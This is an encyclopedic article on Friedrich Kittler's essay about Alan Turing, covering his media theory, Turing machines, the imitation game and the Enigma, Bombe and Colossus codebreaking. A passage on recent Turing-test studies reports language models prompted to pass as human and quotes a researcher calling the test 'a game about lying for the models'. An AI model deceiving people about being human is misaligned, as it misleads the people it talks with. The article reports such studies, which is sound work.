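# Friedrich Kittler's essay "The Artificial Intelligence of World War: Alan Turing"

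## Who Kittler was and how the essay came about

"The Artificial Intelligence of World War: Alan Turing" (in German "Die künstliche Intelligenz des Weltkriegs: Alan Turing") is an essay of some twenty pages by Friedrich Kittler (1943–2011), a German literary scholar who turned to the history of media technology. It first appeared in 1989 or 1990. It is about the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954), who set out the principle of the computer in 1936 and spent the Second World War breaking German ciphers. Kittler treats these two achievements as one story, in which the first working computers were weapons against enemy radio traffic and artificial intelligence descends from secret-service intelligence. Most readers know the essay from Kittler's posthumous collection *Die Wahrheit der technischen Welt* (2013) or its English translation.

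### From Romantic poetry to circuits

Kittler grew up in Rochlitz, a small town in Saxony, in what became East Germany. According to Monoskop's encyclopedia entry *Friedrich Kittler*, his older half-brother, a former wireless operator, built illegal radios from parts of abandoned military aircraft. Gill Partington's obituary, *Friedrich Adolf Kittler, 1943–2011*, adds that Kittler spent holidays at Peenemünde on the Baltic, where traces of V2 rocket production still marked the landscape. The family fled west in 1958. Kittler studied German, Romance languages and philosophy at Freiburg, took his doctorate in 1976 with a thesis on the Swiss writer Conrad Ferdinand Meyer, and stayed on to teach. He became professor of modern German literature at Bochum in 1987 and moved in 1993 to a chair at the Humboldt University in Berlin, where he taught Unix and C programming as well as the history of media.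 The Turing essay dates from his Bochum years, in the middle of the period from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s in which Heilmann and Schröter, in *Friedrich A. Kittler*, place most of his work on media in the narrower sense.

Kittler learned from the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault to ask which rules and institutions govern what people can say and record in a given period, rather than what the author meant, as older critics did. Foucault worked from written evidence, but Kittler thought that by 1900 much of what a culture stored was no longer writing, so he extended the method to machines. His first major book, *Aufschreibesysteme 1800/1900* (1985; in English *Discourse Networks*), starts with Goethe and goes on to the age of the gramophone and the typewriter. Much of the vocabulary (channel, signal, noise) comes from the American engineer Claude Shannon, whose theory of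 communication measures information without regard to its meaning.

"Technical media" is Kittler's term for apparatus that stores, transmits or processes data, from the gramophone to the computer. Writing can store only what fits into letters, whereas a gramophone also records a cough or a scraping chair. In the Turing essay, Kittler credits film and the gramophone with breaking writing's ancient monopoly. He divides the later history by function, linking the trench warfare of 1914–18 to storage media and the Blitzkrieg to transmission media such as VHF radio. The computer completes the series because it stores, transmits and calculates in every loop of its program.

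Kittler also drew on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who distinguished three orders of human experience, the real, the imaginary and the symbolic. The symbolic is the order of language and signs, in which each element is defined only by its difference from the others. Kittler matched each order with a machine. As Partington explains, the gramophone goes with the real because it records raw noise that no system of signs can absorb. Film goes with the imaginary because it makes separate still pictures appear as a continuous whole, and the typewriter goes with the symbolic.

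The Turing essay relies on this last pairing. A typewriter has a fixed stock of keys and prints the same letter whoever strikes them. If language fundamentally consists of such separate, interchangeable marks, a machine can process it, and Kittler accepted that conclusion. He titled a 1989 essay "Die Welt des Symbolischen – eine Welt der Maschine" ("The World of the Symbolic – A World of the Machine"). He also asserted "Nur was schaltbar ist, ist überhaupt", roughly "only what can be switched exists at all". Moving from "language has discrete elements" to "the symbolic is what machines process" is a large step, and he tends to take it by declaring the two identical.

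### Turing and the secret of Bletchley Park

Turing came from a family in the Indian colonial service, went to school at Sherborne and studied mathematics at Cambridge. In a 1936 paper, he described the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes marks on a paper tape by fixed rules, and used it to prove that there are mathematical questions no mechanical method can solve. Three days after the war began in 1939, Britain's codebreaking service, the Government Code and Cypher School, took him on. At Bletchley Park, the service's country house, he and Gordon Welchman designed the British version of the Bombe, a machine for finding the settings of the German cipher machine Enigma. Post Office engineers designed and built Colossus, the electronic machine that helped to break a different German cipher.

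After the war Turing designed a computer, the ACE. He wrote about thinking machines in a 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery", and again in a 1950 article, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which describes the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a human by typed answers alone. In 1952 a court convicted him for a homosexual relationship, and he lost his security clearance. He died of cyanide poisoning in 1954, and the inquest returned a verdict of suicide.

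Kittler describes Turing as an inky schoolboy and covers the 1936 paper, the war and the poisoned apple, but he leaves out the papers of 1948 and 1950 and does not discuss the Turing test. He can hardly have overlooked the later papers, since he had already edited a volume of Turing's writings. He mentions the imitation game once, in half a line, where it refers to Bletchley Park, whose staff had organised their work as a miniature of the German army's signals network.

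Before the mid-1970s hardly anyone outside the secret services could have written about Turing in this way. On 28 August 1945 President Truman ordered that everything about wartime codebreaking stay secret, and the British kept quiet as well. The story became public only in 1974 (Kittler says 1975). In 1983 the British mathematician Andrew Hodges published his biography *Alan Turing: The Enigma*, which described both Turing and the machinery, so Kittler, a Germanist in Freiburg, didn't need access to an archive. In the essay Kittler quotes Hodges's remark "Intelligence had won the war" and observes that the English word covers minds, secret services and information machines alike, an ambiguity his title also depends on.

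Kittler also argued that because defence ministries usually keep their files closed for thirty years, historians can see only old secrets, while the current state of machine intelligence remains hidden in the Pentagon. The complaint is fair but convenient, since it lets him extend his argument from 1943 to the 1980s through a period for which nobody could check his claims.

German readers already had a portrait of Turing in a poem by Hans Magnus Enzensberger, where the eccentric inventor still runs zigzag across the stubble fields around Cambridge on damp autumn days. Kittler cites the poem near the start of the essay and politely dismisses it. He writes that once artificial intelligences exist, even the most intelligent poetry turns into myth or anecdote, and that Turing's ghost is much more likely to haunt the computers sold in department stores.

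### Earlier writings on Turing

Kittler had already used the ghost in the title of a short article in 1984, a year after Hodges's biography. The article, "Das Gespenst im Computer. Alan Turing und die moderne Kriegsmaschine" ("The Ghost in the Computer: Alan Turing and the Modern War Machine"), appeared in the Düsseldorf magazine *Überblick*. Its title also links Turing to the war machine, as the later essay does at length.

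The next piece was "No Such Agency", Kittler's review of James Bamford's book on the National Security Agency (NSA), the American service that intercepts communications. The Berlin newspaper *taz* printed it on 11 October 1986 and again in January 2014, after Edward Snowden had leaked NSA documents. In *Kittler on the NSA*, Feigelfeld and Parikka introduce an English translation and mention that Kittler had recently bought his first computer and taken up programming when he wrote the review. Much of the later essay already appears in the review in shorter form. Kittler describes a recording, played on Italian radio, in which Guglielmo Marconi regrets that anyone can listen in on wireless messages. He also writes that Stalin condemned cybernetics as a bourgeois deviation and that the NSA monitors about one in every thousand telecommunications worldwide. He sets the two enemy machines, Enigma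 and Colossus, against each other, and says that only a machine like Colossus could read what a machine like Enigma wrote.

Kittler had earlier written in the newspaper that Turing himself started developing the first computer in 1940. In the essay, he identifies the first computer as Colossus, dates it to 1943 and credits it to the Post Office Research Station at Dollis Hill. This is an improvement, though he still describes Colossus as an implementation of Turing's idea.

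English-speaking readers know Kittler best for *Grammophon Film Typewriter*, also from 1986. It has a part for each of the three machines in its title, and the typewriter part closes with Turing, Enigma and Colossus. A year later he and Bernhard Dotzler, one of his students, published a German edition of Turing's papers with the Berlin publisher Brinkmann und Bose. They called it *Intelligence Service*, using the same play on words. It came with a computer disk and an afterword by Kittler of more than twenty pages. By the time of the essay he had been writing about Turing for at least five years, for a magazine, a newspaper, a book and an edition, so he could compress his ideas, which accounts for some of the essay's density.

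### Where the essay first appeared

The place of first publication is harder to establish than it should be, because the references point to three different books.

Monoskop's bibliography lists the essay's first printing as pages 187 to 202 of a 1987 volume called *Medien*. That cannot be right, because according to its library record the volume has only 190 pages, and the notes on contributors begin on page 189. Kittler's own piece in the volume is about Wagner. The volume does include an essay on Turing, Dotzler's *Die Revolution der Denkart und das Denken der Maschine* (pages 150 to 163), which compares him with Kant. Perhaps someone confused it with Kittler's essay on Turing.

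The source notes in Kittler's 2013 collection list a different first printing, in *Das Subjekt der Dichtung* (1990), a volume in honour of the literary scholar Gerhard Kaiser, which Kittler edited with Gerhard Buhr and Horst Turk. The page numbers are again 187 to 202. If an essay had been printed before the version used, the notes add the earlier printing in square brackets, but they add none for this essay. The publisher of the 1990 volume also gave permission for the reprint, which suggests that the essay is in it.

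The Swiss media scholar Dominik Landwehr cites a third book, *Arsenale der Seele*, which Kittler edited with Georg Christoph Tholen. It came out on 23 October 1989 and has 234 pages, so an essay on pages 187 to 202 would fit. Some minor evidence supports Landwehr. Monoskop's list runs roughly by year and places the Turing essay among the items of 1989, although the entry itself has the dates 1987 and 1990. The volume for Kaiser contains another piece by Kittler, on pages 399 to 410, and it would be a little odd for an editor to include two of his own pieces in a book honouring somebody else. The source notes are also not fully reliable, since they misdate *Medien* to 1986.

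This evidence does not prove either date. The 1990 volume is better documented, but 1989 remains quite possible, and checking the contents page of *Arsenale der Seele* would settle the question. The date matters little to the argument. In either year Kittler was writing for readers who still thought in terms of the Cold War, and his example of an intelligent weapon is a cruise missile on its way to Kiev.

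### The collected edition and the argument in brief

The essay reached a wider public through the 2013 collection, which Suhrkamp published two years after Kittler's death. The editor, the Stanford literary scholar Hans Ulrich Gumbrecht, chose work from almost four decades and arranged it in three parts, moving from Romantic literature through the history of media to ancient Greece. The Turing essay is in the second part (pages 232 to 252), next to pieces on signal and noise, Germany's unconditional surrender and the design of microprocessors. In his afterword, Gumbrecht calls Kittler a mythographer, though one who never gave up the gestures of strict factuality. He means this as praise, but it is also a reason to be careful about relying on the essay for the history of Bletchley Park.

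Stanford University Press published Erik Butler's English translation in 2014 as *The Truth of the Technological World*. According to the publisher, the book contains twenty-three pieces by Kittler. The Turing essay is the thirteenth (pages 178 to 194).

In outline, Kittler argues that Turing's machine of 1936 is a typewriter reduced to its basic principle, and that it already meets a formal definition of intelligence because it can store, transmit and calculate. The war turned this principle into hardware, because an army that steered tanks, submarines and aircraft by radio had to encipher its messages by machine, and only a more powerful machine could read them in time. Once a machine could let an intermediate result determine its next command, humans were no longer alone in being able to follow an order of the form "if this, then that", and in his view weapons became subjects in their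 own right. After 1945 the victors declared the matter secret, and Turing's invention passed from a declining British Empire to the United States and the computers of the NSA.

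## Thinking as something a machine can carry out

The first half of Kittler's argument does not depend on the war. Any thinking that someone can write down consists of arranging separate signs and replacing them with others. In 1936 Turing described a machine that can do this by fixed rules, so thinking, in this sense, can go on without a human being. Kittler never states the steps this plainly, because he prefers to tell them as history. Heilmann and Schröter note that this history, in the Turing essay, begins with God's "binary distinction" between day and night.

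The argument depends mostly on its first step, for which Kittler relied on Lacan. His essay "The World of the Symbolic" draws on a seminar that Lacan gave in 1954–55. Lacan used coin tosses to illustrate how rules can arise among signs without anyone intending them. In his example, heads is a plus, tails is a minus, and every run of three neighbouring tosses gets a number: 1 if all three match, 3 if they alternate, and 2 otherwise. The tosses are random, but the numbers follow a kind of grammar. A 3 can never directly follow a 1, because neighbouring runs share two tosses, and after a 1 those two are the same.

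Lacan treated consciousness similarly. He imagined a camera photographing a mountain's reflection in a lake after all humans had vanished, and suggested that the camera is conscious of its image in the same way a brain is. Kittler concluded that "so-called Man" is unnecessary for the process.

### A machine that adds one

A Turing machine has a paper tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A table tells it what to do for each combination of state and scanned sign. It can write a sign, move one square left or right, change its state or halt. An example in Warnke's *Das Medium in Turings Maschine* adds a 1 to a row of 1s, starting from a blank square to the left of the row:

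| Scanned square | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | move right, stay in state 1 | write 1, go to state 3 | no rule |
| 1 | move right, go to state 2 | move right, stay in state 2 | halt |

Suppose the tape holds two 1s and the head is on the blank just before them. The machine moves right in state 1 and reads the first 1, then switches to state 2 and moves right again. It passes over the second 1 and reaches a blank, where it writes a 1 and switches to state 3. In state 3 it scans the 1 it has just written and halts. The tape now holds three 1s, so the machine has added one to two without any concept of number.

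Turing designed one machine, the universal machine, that can do the sums of any other. A machine's table is a finite text, so it can be written on a tape in a standard code. The universal machine follows its own table to look up what the described machine would do, and then does it. Warnke emphasises that all the complexity of the imitated machine moves onto the tape. Modern computers work on the same principle when they run a program.

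Kittler can call this device a typewriter reduced to its principle because both use a fixed set of signs and work on one place at a time as the paper shifts. Hodges had suggested in his biography that Turing may have started from a typewriter, whose shift key gives the same keystroke two different results, much as a state does. The comparison is good but incomplete, because a typewriter can't read what it has typed or choose the next key. The typist does both. Kittler points out in *Grammophon Film Typewriter* that "typewriter" once meant the woman at the keys as well as the machine, and Turing's device is a typewriter in both senses because the typist's instructions are built in.

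### What Turing proved in 1936

The 1936 paper proves limits on what such machines can do. One can put all possible tables in a numbered list, but there are too many real numbers (all the points on a line) for any list. So for most real numbers, no machine can compute the digits.

Turing also proved that no machine can tell from every table whether the machine it describes will go on printing the digits 0 and 1 for ever or get stuck. If one could, it could be used to build a second machine that goes through the tables of all the machines that never get stuck, computes the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second and so on, and prints the opposite digit each time. This second machine would never get stuck, so its own table would be on the list, say in fortieth place. Its fortieth digit would then have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible. Turing used this result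 to show that no mechanical method can decide, for every formula of logic, whether it is provable. The German mathematician David Hilbert had hoped for such a method.

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following explicit rules. Nobody can prove this in the way Turing proved his theorems, because "following explicit rules" is an everyday notion, but mathematicians generally accept it. Kittler relies on it for his bold claim that the computer ends the history of media because later machines can only be faster or larger. He later doubted this claim. In a 2007 interview that Heilmann and Schröter quote, he said that with quantum computing "Turing has turned out not to be the technical end of history". He could have conceded less, since a Turing machine can solve every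 problem a quantum computer could, though some much more slowly.

Neither the theorems nor the thesis implies that a human mind is a Turing machine. Turing compared his machine with a man computing a number, which is a small part of human thinking. Kittler does not address this difference, and by his formal definition of intelligence, the three-state adder is arguably intelligent too.

### The imitation game

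Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" and replaces it with a party game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Read literally, the test compares the machine's success at passing for a woman with the man's. Most later versions drop the man and woman, and the interrogator only has to decide which player is human.

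Turing wanted the answers typed, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator could not use voices as clues. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a personal version of the game, points out that this was a separate prediction about the year 2000, although many people have treated its figures as the pass mark.

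In *Grammophon Film Typewriter*, Kittler describes the imitation game as a computer and a human exchanging text by teleprinter while a "censor", who also sees only writing, decides which is which. The censor has no access to voice, handwriting or body. In Lacan's terms, the teleprinter removes the real and the imaginary and leaves only the symbolic to judge. The typewriter had already done part of this. Stanford University Press's description of *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* summarises Kittler's view that typing turned writing from the unique expression of a person into "a sequence of naked material signifiers". A human who agrees to play the game agrees to appear as such a sequence, and so competes in the machine's own medium.

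### Where the test stands now

Machines now pass the Turing test, at least in text. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat with a person and a language model simultaneously, then pick the person. According to *Who are you?*, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of games when it had instructions to play a particular character, and those instructions mattered a great deal. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the three-player study in 2026. In the pair's earlier two-player games, the older GPT-4 with its best prompt convinced judges it was human 49.7% of the time, compared with 66% for real people. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told UC San Diego Today in *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

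Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, objected that nobody had followed Turing's instructions. They removed the time limit and ran the man-imitates-woman game as a benchmark, and only one participant mistook their model, a version of GPT-4, for the human. This suggested that five minutes was too short for judges, but Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, got a very different outcome when they tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish and without a time limit. They expected it to fail because models have seen far less Finnish than English, but in 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 could not decide. The sample is small, and the figures are compatible with judges who do noticeably better than guessing.

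In 23 exchanges, the Finnish judges named colloquial language as the mark of a human, but they were right in only 2, because the slang usually came from the model. Kittler would hardly have been surprised, since slang consists of signs like any other words. Bodily experience was harder to imitate. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier game among rock climbers in which a model knew the jargon but could not talk convincingly about fear. Judges can therefore still use their own bodily experience to choose questions, even though typing removes the body from the exchange.

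Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, also brought the voice back into Turing's test. They recorded short conversations with nine speech systems and asked 397 listeners whether one of the speakers was a machine. Listeners judged the systems to be human in 7% to 31% of cases, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems' logic and memory came close to human level, but their regular rhythm and lack of hesitations and breath sounds gave them away. The missing features are roughly what Kittler assigned to the gramophone and the real. The result fits his 1986 scheme strikingly well, but the data end in September 2025 and newer voice models may do better. Computers also process breath sounds as numbers, so the result doesn't show that they can never reproduce the human voice.

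### The conditional jump

A conditional jump is an instruction that makes a program's next step depend on an earlier result. To multiply 7 by 5, for example, a program can add 7 to a running total, subtract 1 from a counter that started at 5, and jump back to the addition unless the counter has reached zero. Without the jump, a programmer would have to write out every addition in advance.

Kittler gives the conditional jump instruction great importance. In *Grammophon Film Typewriter* he takes up Lacan's comparison of human language with the dance of bees, which gives other bees a direction and distance to fly. Human language can also express a conditional order, such as to go to a certain place and change direction on seeing a certain thing. Kittler calls bees projectiles and humans cruise missiles. Lacan connected the ability to express conditional orders with being a subject. A computer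 with conditional jumps can follow such orders, so Kittler calls it a subject as well.

"Subject" here has Lacan's sense, not that of someone with an inner life. Harpold (2012), in *The Underside of the Digital Field*, uses the word for a "subject of language", whose dealings with media and other people depend on relations that language sets up. The word also has its older sense of someone under another's rule. A review in Mediamatic reads "The World of the Symbolic" as the theoretical version of Kittler's claim that we have all become subjects of machines that process language.

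In the Turing essay, Kittler adds that computers have taken over their own reproduction. He means computer-aided design, in which each generation of chips helps to produce a more complex one. Heilmann and Schröter agree that since the 1970s nobody has been able to design a new microprocessor without existing computers. But Kittler's wording leaves out the engineers and the people who decided what the new chip was for.

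The larger difficulty is that the condition is so easy to meet. Every entry in the adder's table already has the form "if you scan this sign in this state, do that", so a machine that adds 1 to 2 would be a subject too. Kittler might accept this, since he dates the principle to 1936. But Lacan's account of language includes, besides conditional orders, speech that commits the speaker and gives the listener a new standing, such as "You are my wife". A conditional jump doesn't commit anyone to anything, so Kittler has shown that computers satisfy only one part of Lacan's description of a subject, yet he calls them subjects.

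### Does passing show thinking?

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a work on games and machine learning, the imitation game only tests whether people believe that a computer behaves like a person. Human behaviour is sometimes unintelligent, and it doesn't include some intelligent behaviour, such as fast and faultless arithmetic. ELIZA, a simple conversation program from 1966, fooled some people without doing anything that deserves to be called thinking.

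In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding any of them. A year later Ned Block described a machine that looks up every reply in a vast stored list of sensible conversations. Both would pass Turing's test, but neither seems to be thinking about what it says. Segersven and Henttonen reply that people who raise this objection underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. That is a fair answer to anyone who regards passing as a mere trick, but it doesn't show that Searle's man understands Chinese.

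Going by "The World of the Symbolic", Kittler would probably answer that the missing understanding belongs to the imaginary, like the image in the lake, and that people have only ever had access to each other's signs. He would admit that the judge receives only symbols, because on his view written thinking contains nothing else. This is consistent, but it settles the matter by definition. If thinking means what passes through a teleprinter, then a machine that does well over one thinks, and Searle was asking about something else. The conclusion holds for thinking that people can write down, but Kittler tends to drop that qualification.

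*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) interprets Turing's paper as a thought experiment to show that digital computers could be more than advanced calculators, so he may not have meant the game as a contest. On that reading, a score of 73% matters less than the idea that a calculating machine might be able to converse at all. This fits Kittler's essay fairly well, since he too was interested in the principle and paid little attention to scores.

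### Machines that learn

Turing's 1948 report raises a different problem, because the learning it describes is very unlike a sealed typewriter following its table. He proposed networks of simple units, connected at random, that a teacher could train by changing the connections. He thought a machine should roam the countryside if it was to find things out for itself, though he worried about the danger to ordinary citizens. He also wrote that an isolated human being develops no intellectual power, and that a person has to spend about twenty years absorbing the techniques of others.

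Warnke finds that teaching such a machine does not take it beyond the limits Turing described in 1936. Once the lessons end, the result is again a finite program that computes only what a Turing machine can compute. If the teacher works by a fixed method, one can program that method too. Kittler would probably have agreed. In "There Is No Software", an essay from the early 1990s, he argues that every program comes down to instructions in the hardware and finally to differences in voltage. On that view, a trained network on a digital chip would also be a long row of signs.

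In the same essay, Kittler also complains that digital machines must keep their elements isolated from one another to be programmable, and he looks forward to densely connected hardware that nobody could program. He evidently did not believe that symbol processing covered everything worth having.

Today's language models fit Kittler's argument only in part. Their input and output are discrete signs, as he would expect, and they run on ordinary digital hardware. But no programmer wrote the rules by which they choose a word. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains that they learn statistical patterns in human language and use them to predict the next word. Kittler's machine subject received explicit commands, and a trained model has few that anyone could read out. His conclusion that thinking does not need a human being also becomes ambiguous, because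 a model can produce answers with nobody present but learned to do so from an enormous amount of human-written text.

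## War and codebreaking as the origin of machine intelligence

The other half of Kittler's argument is that thinking machines came from the Second World War. Dominik Landwehr quotes him on this in *Mythos Enigma* (2008), a study of the stories people tell about the German cipher machine. In short, Kittler writes, the war simply set two typewriters against each other. Enigma and the *Geheimschreiber*, or "secret writer", were on one side, and on the other were devices called Bombe, Oriental Goddess or Colossus, which he says owed their prophetic or gigantic names to their ability to decode the same system.

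Kittler had gone further in *Grammophon Film Typewriter*. In a line that Heilmann and Schröter quote, he says that true wars take place between media, communication technologies and streams of data, and are not about people or fatherlands.

The title's pun on "intelligence" lets "the artificial intelligence of world war" also mean a secret service turned into a machine. The pun works only in English, because the German *Intelligenz* does not cover spying. Landwehr takes the phrase to refer to Turing himself, which the colon in the title allows. But the pun isn't evidence that artificial intelligence descends from spying. John McCarthy and his colleagues, who set up artificial intelligence as a research programme in 1955, used "intelligence" to mean mental ability. They wanted to describe every feature of it so precisely that a machine could simulate it, according to a passage quoted by the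 Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation. Whether the two kinds of intelligence have a common history depends on what the codebreaking machines did.

### How Enigma worked

Jack Copeland's *Enigma* explains that the machine looked something like an old-fashioned typewriter but printed nothing. It had 26 keys and 26 small lamps, each behind a letter. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard and three wired wheels to a reflector, which sent it back through the wheels and plugboard to light a lamp. An assistant wrote down each letter, and a radio operator sent the enciphered text in Morse code. At least one wheel turned with every keystroke, so pressing O four times might light Q, M, P and W.

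The substitutions also worked in reverse. If O gave Q at one setting, Q gave O, so a recipient with an identically set machine could type in the ciphertext and read the message off the lamps. The reflector that made this possible also prevented any letter from being enciphered as itself.

The Enigma machine had about 1.59 × 10²⁰ possible settings, not counting the adjustable rings on its wheels. The operator chose three wheels from a box of five and put them in order, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 arrangements. Each wheel could start in any of 26 positions, for 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 combinations. Ten leads on the plugboard joined twenty letters in pairs and left six alone, which can be done in 26! / (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) ways, or about 150 trillion. Multiplying these three numbers gives the total. A machine that tested a million settings a second would need about five million years to try them all.

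Polish mathematicians broke Enigma long before Turing worked on it. In late 1932 Marian Rejewski began to work out the wiring of the wheels, using key tables that a German informant had given the French. He also guessed that the wires from the plugboard entered the wheels in alphabetical order, which the British codebreaker Dillwyn Knox had failed to work out. By early 1938 the Polish cipher bureau was decoding about 75% of the Enigma messages it intercepted. Later that year it built the *bomba*, a motor-driven set of six replica Enigmas that did about 200 hours of human work in two hours.

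In July 1939 the Poles showed the British and French everything they had on Enigma. But Gordon Welchman, who worked on Enigma at Bletchley from the start of the war, wrote in *Codebreaking and Signals Intelligence* that Knox had told him nothing about how the Poles learned what they knew. Kittler's picture of two opposing typewriters has no obvious place for the Poles either.

### What a guessed word was worth

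Codebreakers called a guessed piece of the original message a "crib". Weather stations, for example, began message after message with the same German words. To find where a crib belonged, the codebreaker slid it along the intercepted letters and rejected any position where a letter met itself. Copeland reproduces a message from Turing's own training manual that contains the word ZUSAETZE ("additions"), which starts at the sixth letter:

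| Letter number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted | Q | O | Z | S | I | Q | M | M | K | B |
| Starting at 6 | Z | U | S | A | E | T | Z | E | | |
| Starting at 7 | | Z | U | **S** | A | E | T | Z | E | |
| Starting at 8 | | | **Z** | U | S | A | E | T | Z | E |

The second and third attempts fail because S lines up with S and Z with Z. An eight-letter word rules out only about a quarter of the wrong positions, but a 25-letter phrase rules out more than 60%.

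A well-placed crib also let codebreakers get around the plugboard. In Turing's example, E in the message becomes A in the cipher text at both the second and fifth letters. Suppose the plugboard joins E to an unknown letter x, and A to an unknown letter y. The wheels must then turn x into y at the second letter and y back into x at the fifth. If two sets of wheels, three steps apart, are chained together, feeding in x must give x again, whatever y is.

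The Bombe used this idea. It ran through the wheel positions with many such chains and stopped when every chain returned the letter that went in. At each position it had to try only 26 values of x, instead of 150 trillion plugboard settings. A wrong guess passed a single loop about one time in 26, so a crib with three or more loops left few enough candidates for clerks to check by hand.

The Polish *bomba* relied on the Germans enciphering each message's wheel setting twice, which most of them stopped doing in May 1940. Turing's version attacked the message itself. The first arrived at Bletchley in March 1940, and the mature design contained 36 replica Enigmas and about ten miles of wire. By 1942 Bletchley was deciphering about 39,000 Enigma messages a month.

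The Bombe could only search for Enigma settings. It could not decode messages or do even simple arithmetic. Once the staff had the key, operators typed the messages into British Typex cipher machines adapted to work like Enigmas. These machines are perhaps the nearest thing to the second typewriter in Kittler's sentence.

### The secret writer and the goddess

Landwehr identifies the *Geheimschreiber* as the T52, a teleprinter cipher machine made by Siemens. Colossus was used against a different one, the Lorenz SZ40/42, which the British called Tunny. Germans used *Geheimschreiber* loosely for machines of this type, so Kittler may have meant the Lorenz. If he meant the T52, he was wrong about which machine Colossus was used against. Either way, Enigma and the teleprinter machines were not "the same system".

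A teleprinter represents each character by five signals that are either on or off. The Lorenz machine had twelve wheels that generated a stream of extra characters, which it combined with the message signal by signal. Two equal signals gave "off" and two unequal ones gave "on". The receiving machine restored the text by combining it with the same stream again. In early 1942 Bill Tutte at Bletchley worked out the structure of the machine with pencil and paper, without having seen one. This doesn't fit well with Kittler's view that only a machine could decipher what a machine had enciphered.

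The codebreakers still had to find the wheels' starting positions for each message quickly. Colossus read the intercepted text from a loop of paper tape at 5,000 characters a second, generated the wheel patterns electronically, and compared how the two changed from one character to the next. The first two wheels it tested had 41 and 31 positions, giving 1,271 combinations, and the right one typically produced a few per cent more agreement than chance. Colossus counted the agreements, and the staff decided which score to believe. The work was valuable because so many lines used the cipher. According to the illustrated history *Colossus*, the British knew of 26 Tunny links at the time of the 1944 invasion and named them after sea creatures, with Jellyfish for Berlin–Paris.

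Tommy Flowers and his team at the Post Office finished the first Colossus in December 1943. It was electronic, and operators could adjust it with plugs and switches, but it had no memory for instructions. So it was not the kind of universal machine Turing had described in 1936, and Kittler is wrong to treat it as one. Frederic Williams and Tom Kilburn built the first machine to run a program from its own electronic memory in Manchester in 1948.

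The Oriental Goddess is probably not a machine at all. In his 1974 bestseller *The Ultra Secret*, the former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham recalls being led into a "shrine" in early 1940, where he saw a bronze-coloured face "like some Eastern Goddess". *Ultra revelations* quotes this passage. Winterbotham admits he did not understand computers. A review published by the CIA reports that none of the dozens of Bletchley people the reviewer knew had heard of such a goddess, and that by 1944 the British had almost two hundred devices rather than one. In *A Personal Contribution to the Bombe Story*, Joan Murray, who had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley, finds Winterbotham's ignorance unsurprising because the service told people only what they needed to know. If the goddess was a Bombe, as the date suggests, Kittler counted the same machine twice.

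### Simulating the enemy

The essay doesn't explain how a machine for finding cipher settings could be the ancestor of a thinking one. Kittler came closer to explaining this in a 1998 lecture for the Ars Electronica festival in Linz, *On the History of the Theory of Information Warfare*. He starts from three old tricks of war. (The English translation calls them "lists", almost certainly because the German *Listen* can mean either lists or ruses.) In the first, A tries to find out what his enemy B knows without B noticing. In the second, A tries to pass this on to his own side without B learning of it. In the third, a war game, A plays both parts in his head and calculates every possible move. Kittler then declares that the intelligence of computers arose "not from the modeling of physical processes but from simulating enemy intelligence".

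Kittler cites Turing's 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery" as evidence in a footnote. Turing thought that cryptography might be the most rewarding field for a thinking machine, and he compared the codebreaker with the physicist. The cipher system corresponds to the laws of the universe, the intercepted messages to the evidence, and the key for the day to the constants a physicist has to determine. The main difference is that cryptography is "very easily dealt with by discrete machinery, physics not so easily".

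This is a much better argument than the pun, but Turing's point is almost the opposite of Kittler's. Turing says the two activities are alike and prefers codes for a practical reason. He was also discussing what a machine without a body could usefully do next, and the other fields on his list were games, language learning, translation and mathematics.

Bletchley's machines simulated enemy equipment, not enemy intelligence in any ordinary sense. Working out how the enemy's operators behaved was left to people. Copeland describes how codebreakers exploited German operators who were too lazy to turn the wheels far between messages, and a station that reported every evening that the beacons were lit as ordered. The codebreakers found such habits by reading piles of old messages and keeping careful records, work that the Bombes could not help with.

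Still, Turing wrote the report only three years after the war. In it he also suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search, which is a fair description of what a Bombe did. Kittler has probably found a real connection between this idea and Turing's years at Bletchley.

### Escalation

Kittler's war thesis is that wars drive the invention of new media through escalation. In his account, a new device is a response to an earlier device, usually the enemy's, rather than to a human need, and it leads to the next. In a passage of the Turing essay that Heilmann and Schröter quote, he claims that any machine controlled by an algorithm can be beaten if the enemy's machine has a superset of its algorithms, and that this is exactly what decided the Second World War.

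The race between Enigma and the machines built to break it was one-sided, because the Germans did not know that anyone was reading Enigma and changed it as a general precaution. In 1938 they changed the way they sent the wheel settings, and the Poles responded by building the *bomba*. That December the Germans added two wheels to the original three, which raised the number of wheel orders from 6 to 60, and the Poles could then read army and air force traffic only about one day in ten. The British responded with a larger machine, the Bombe.

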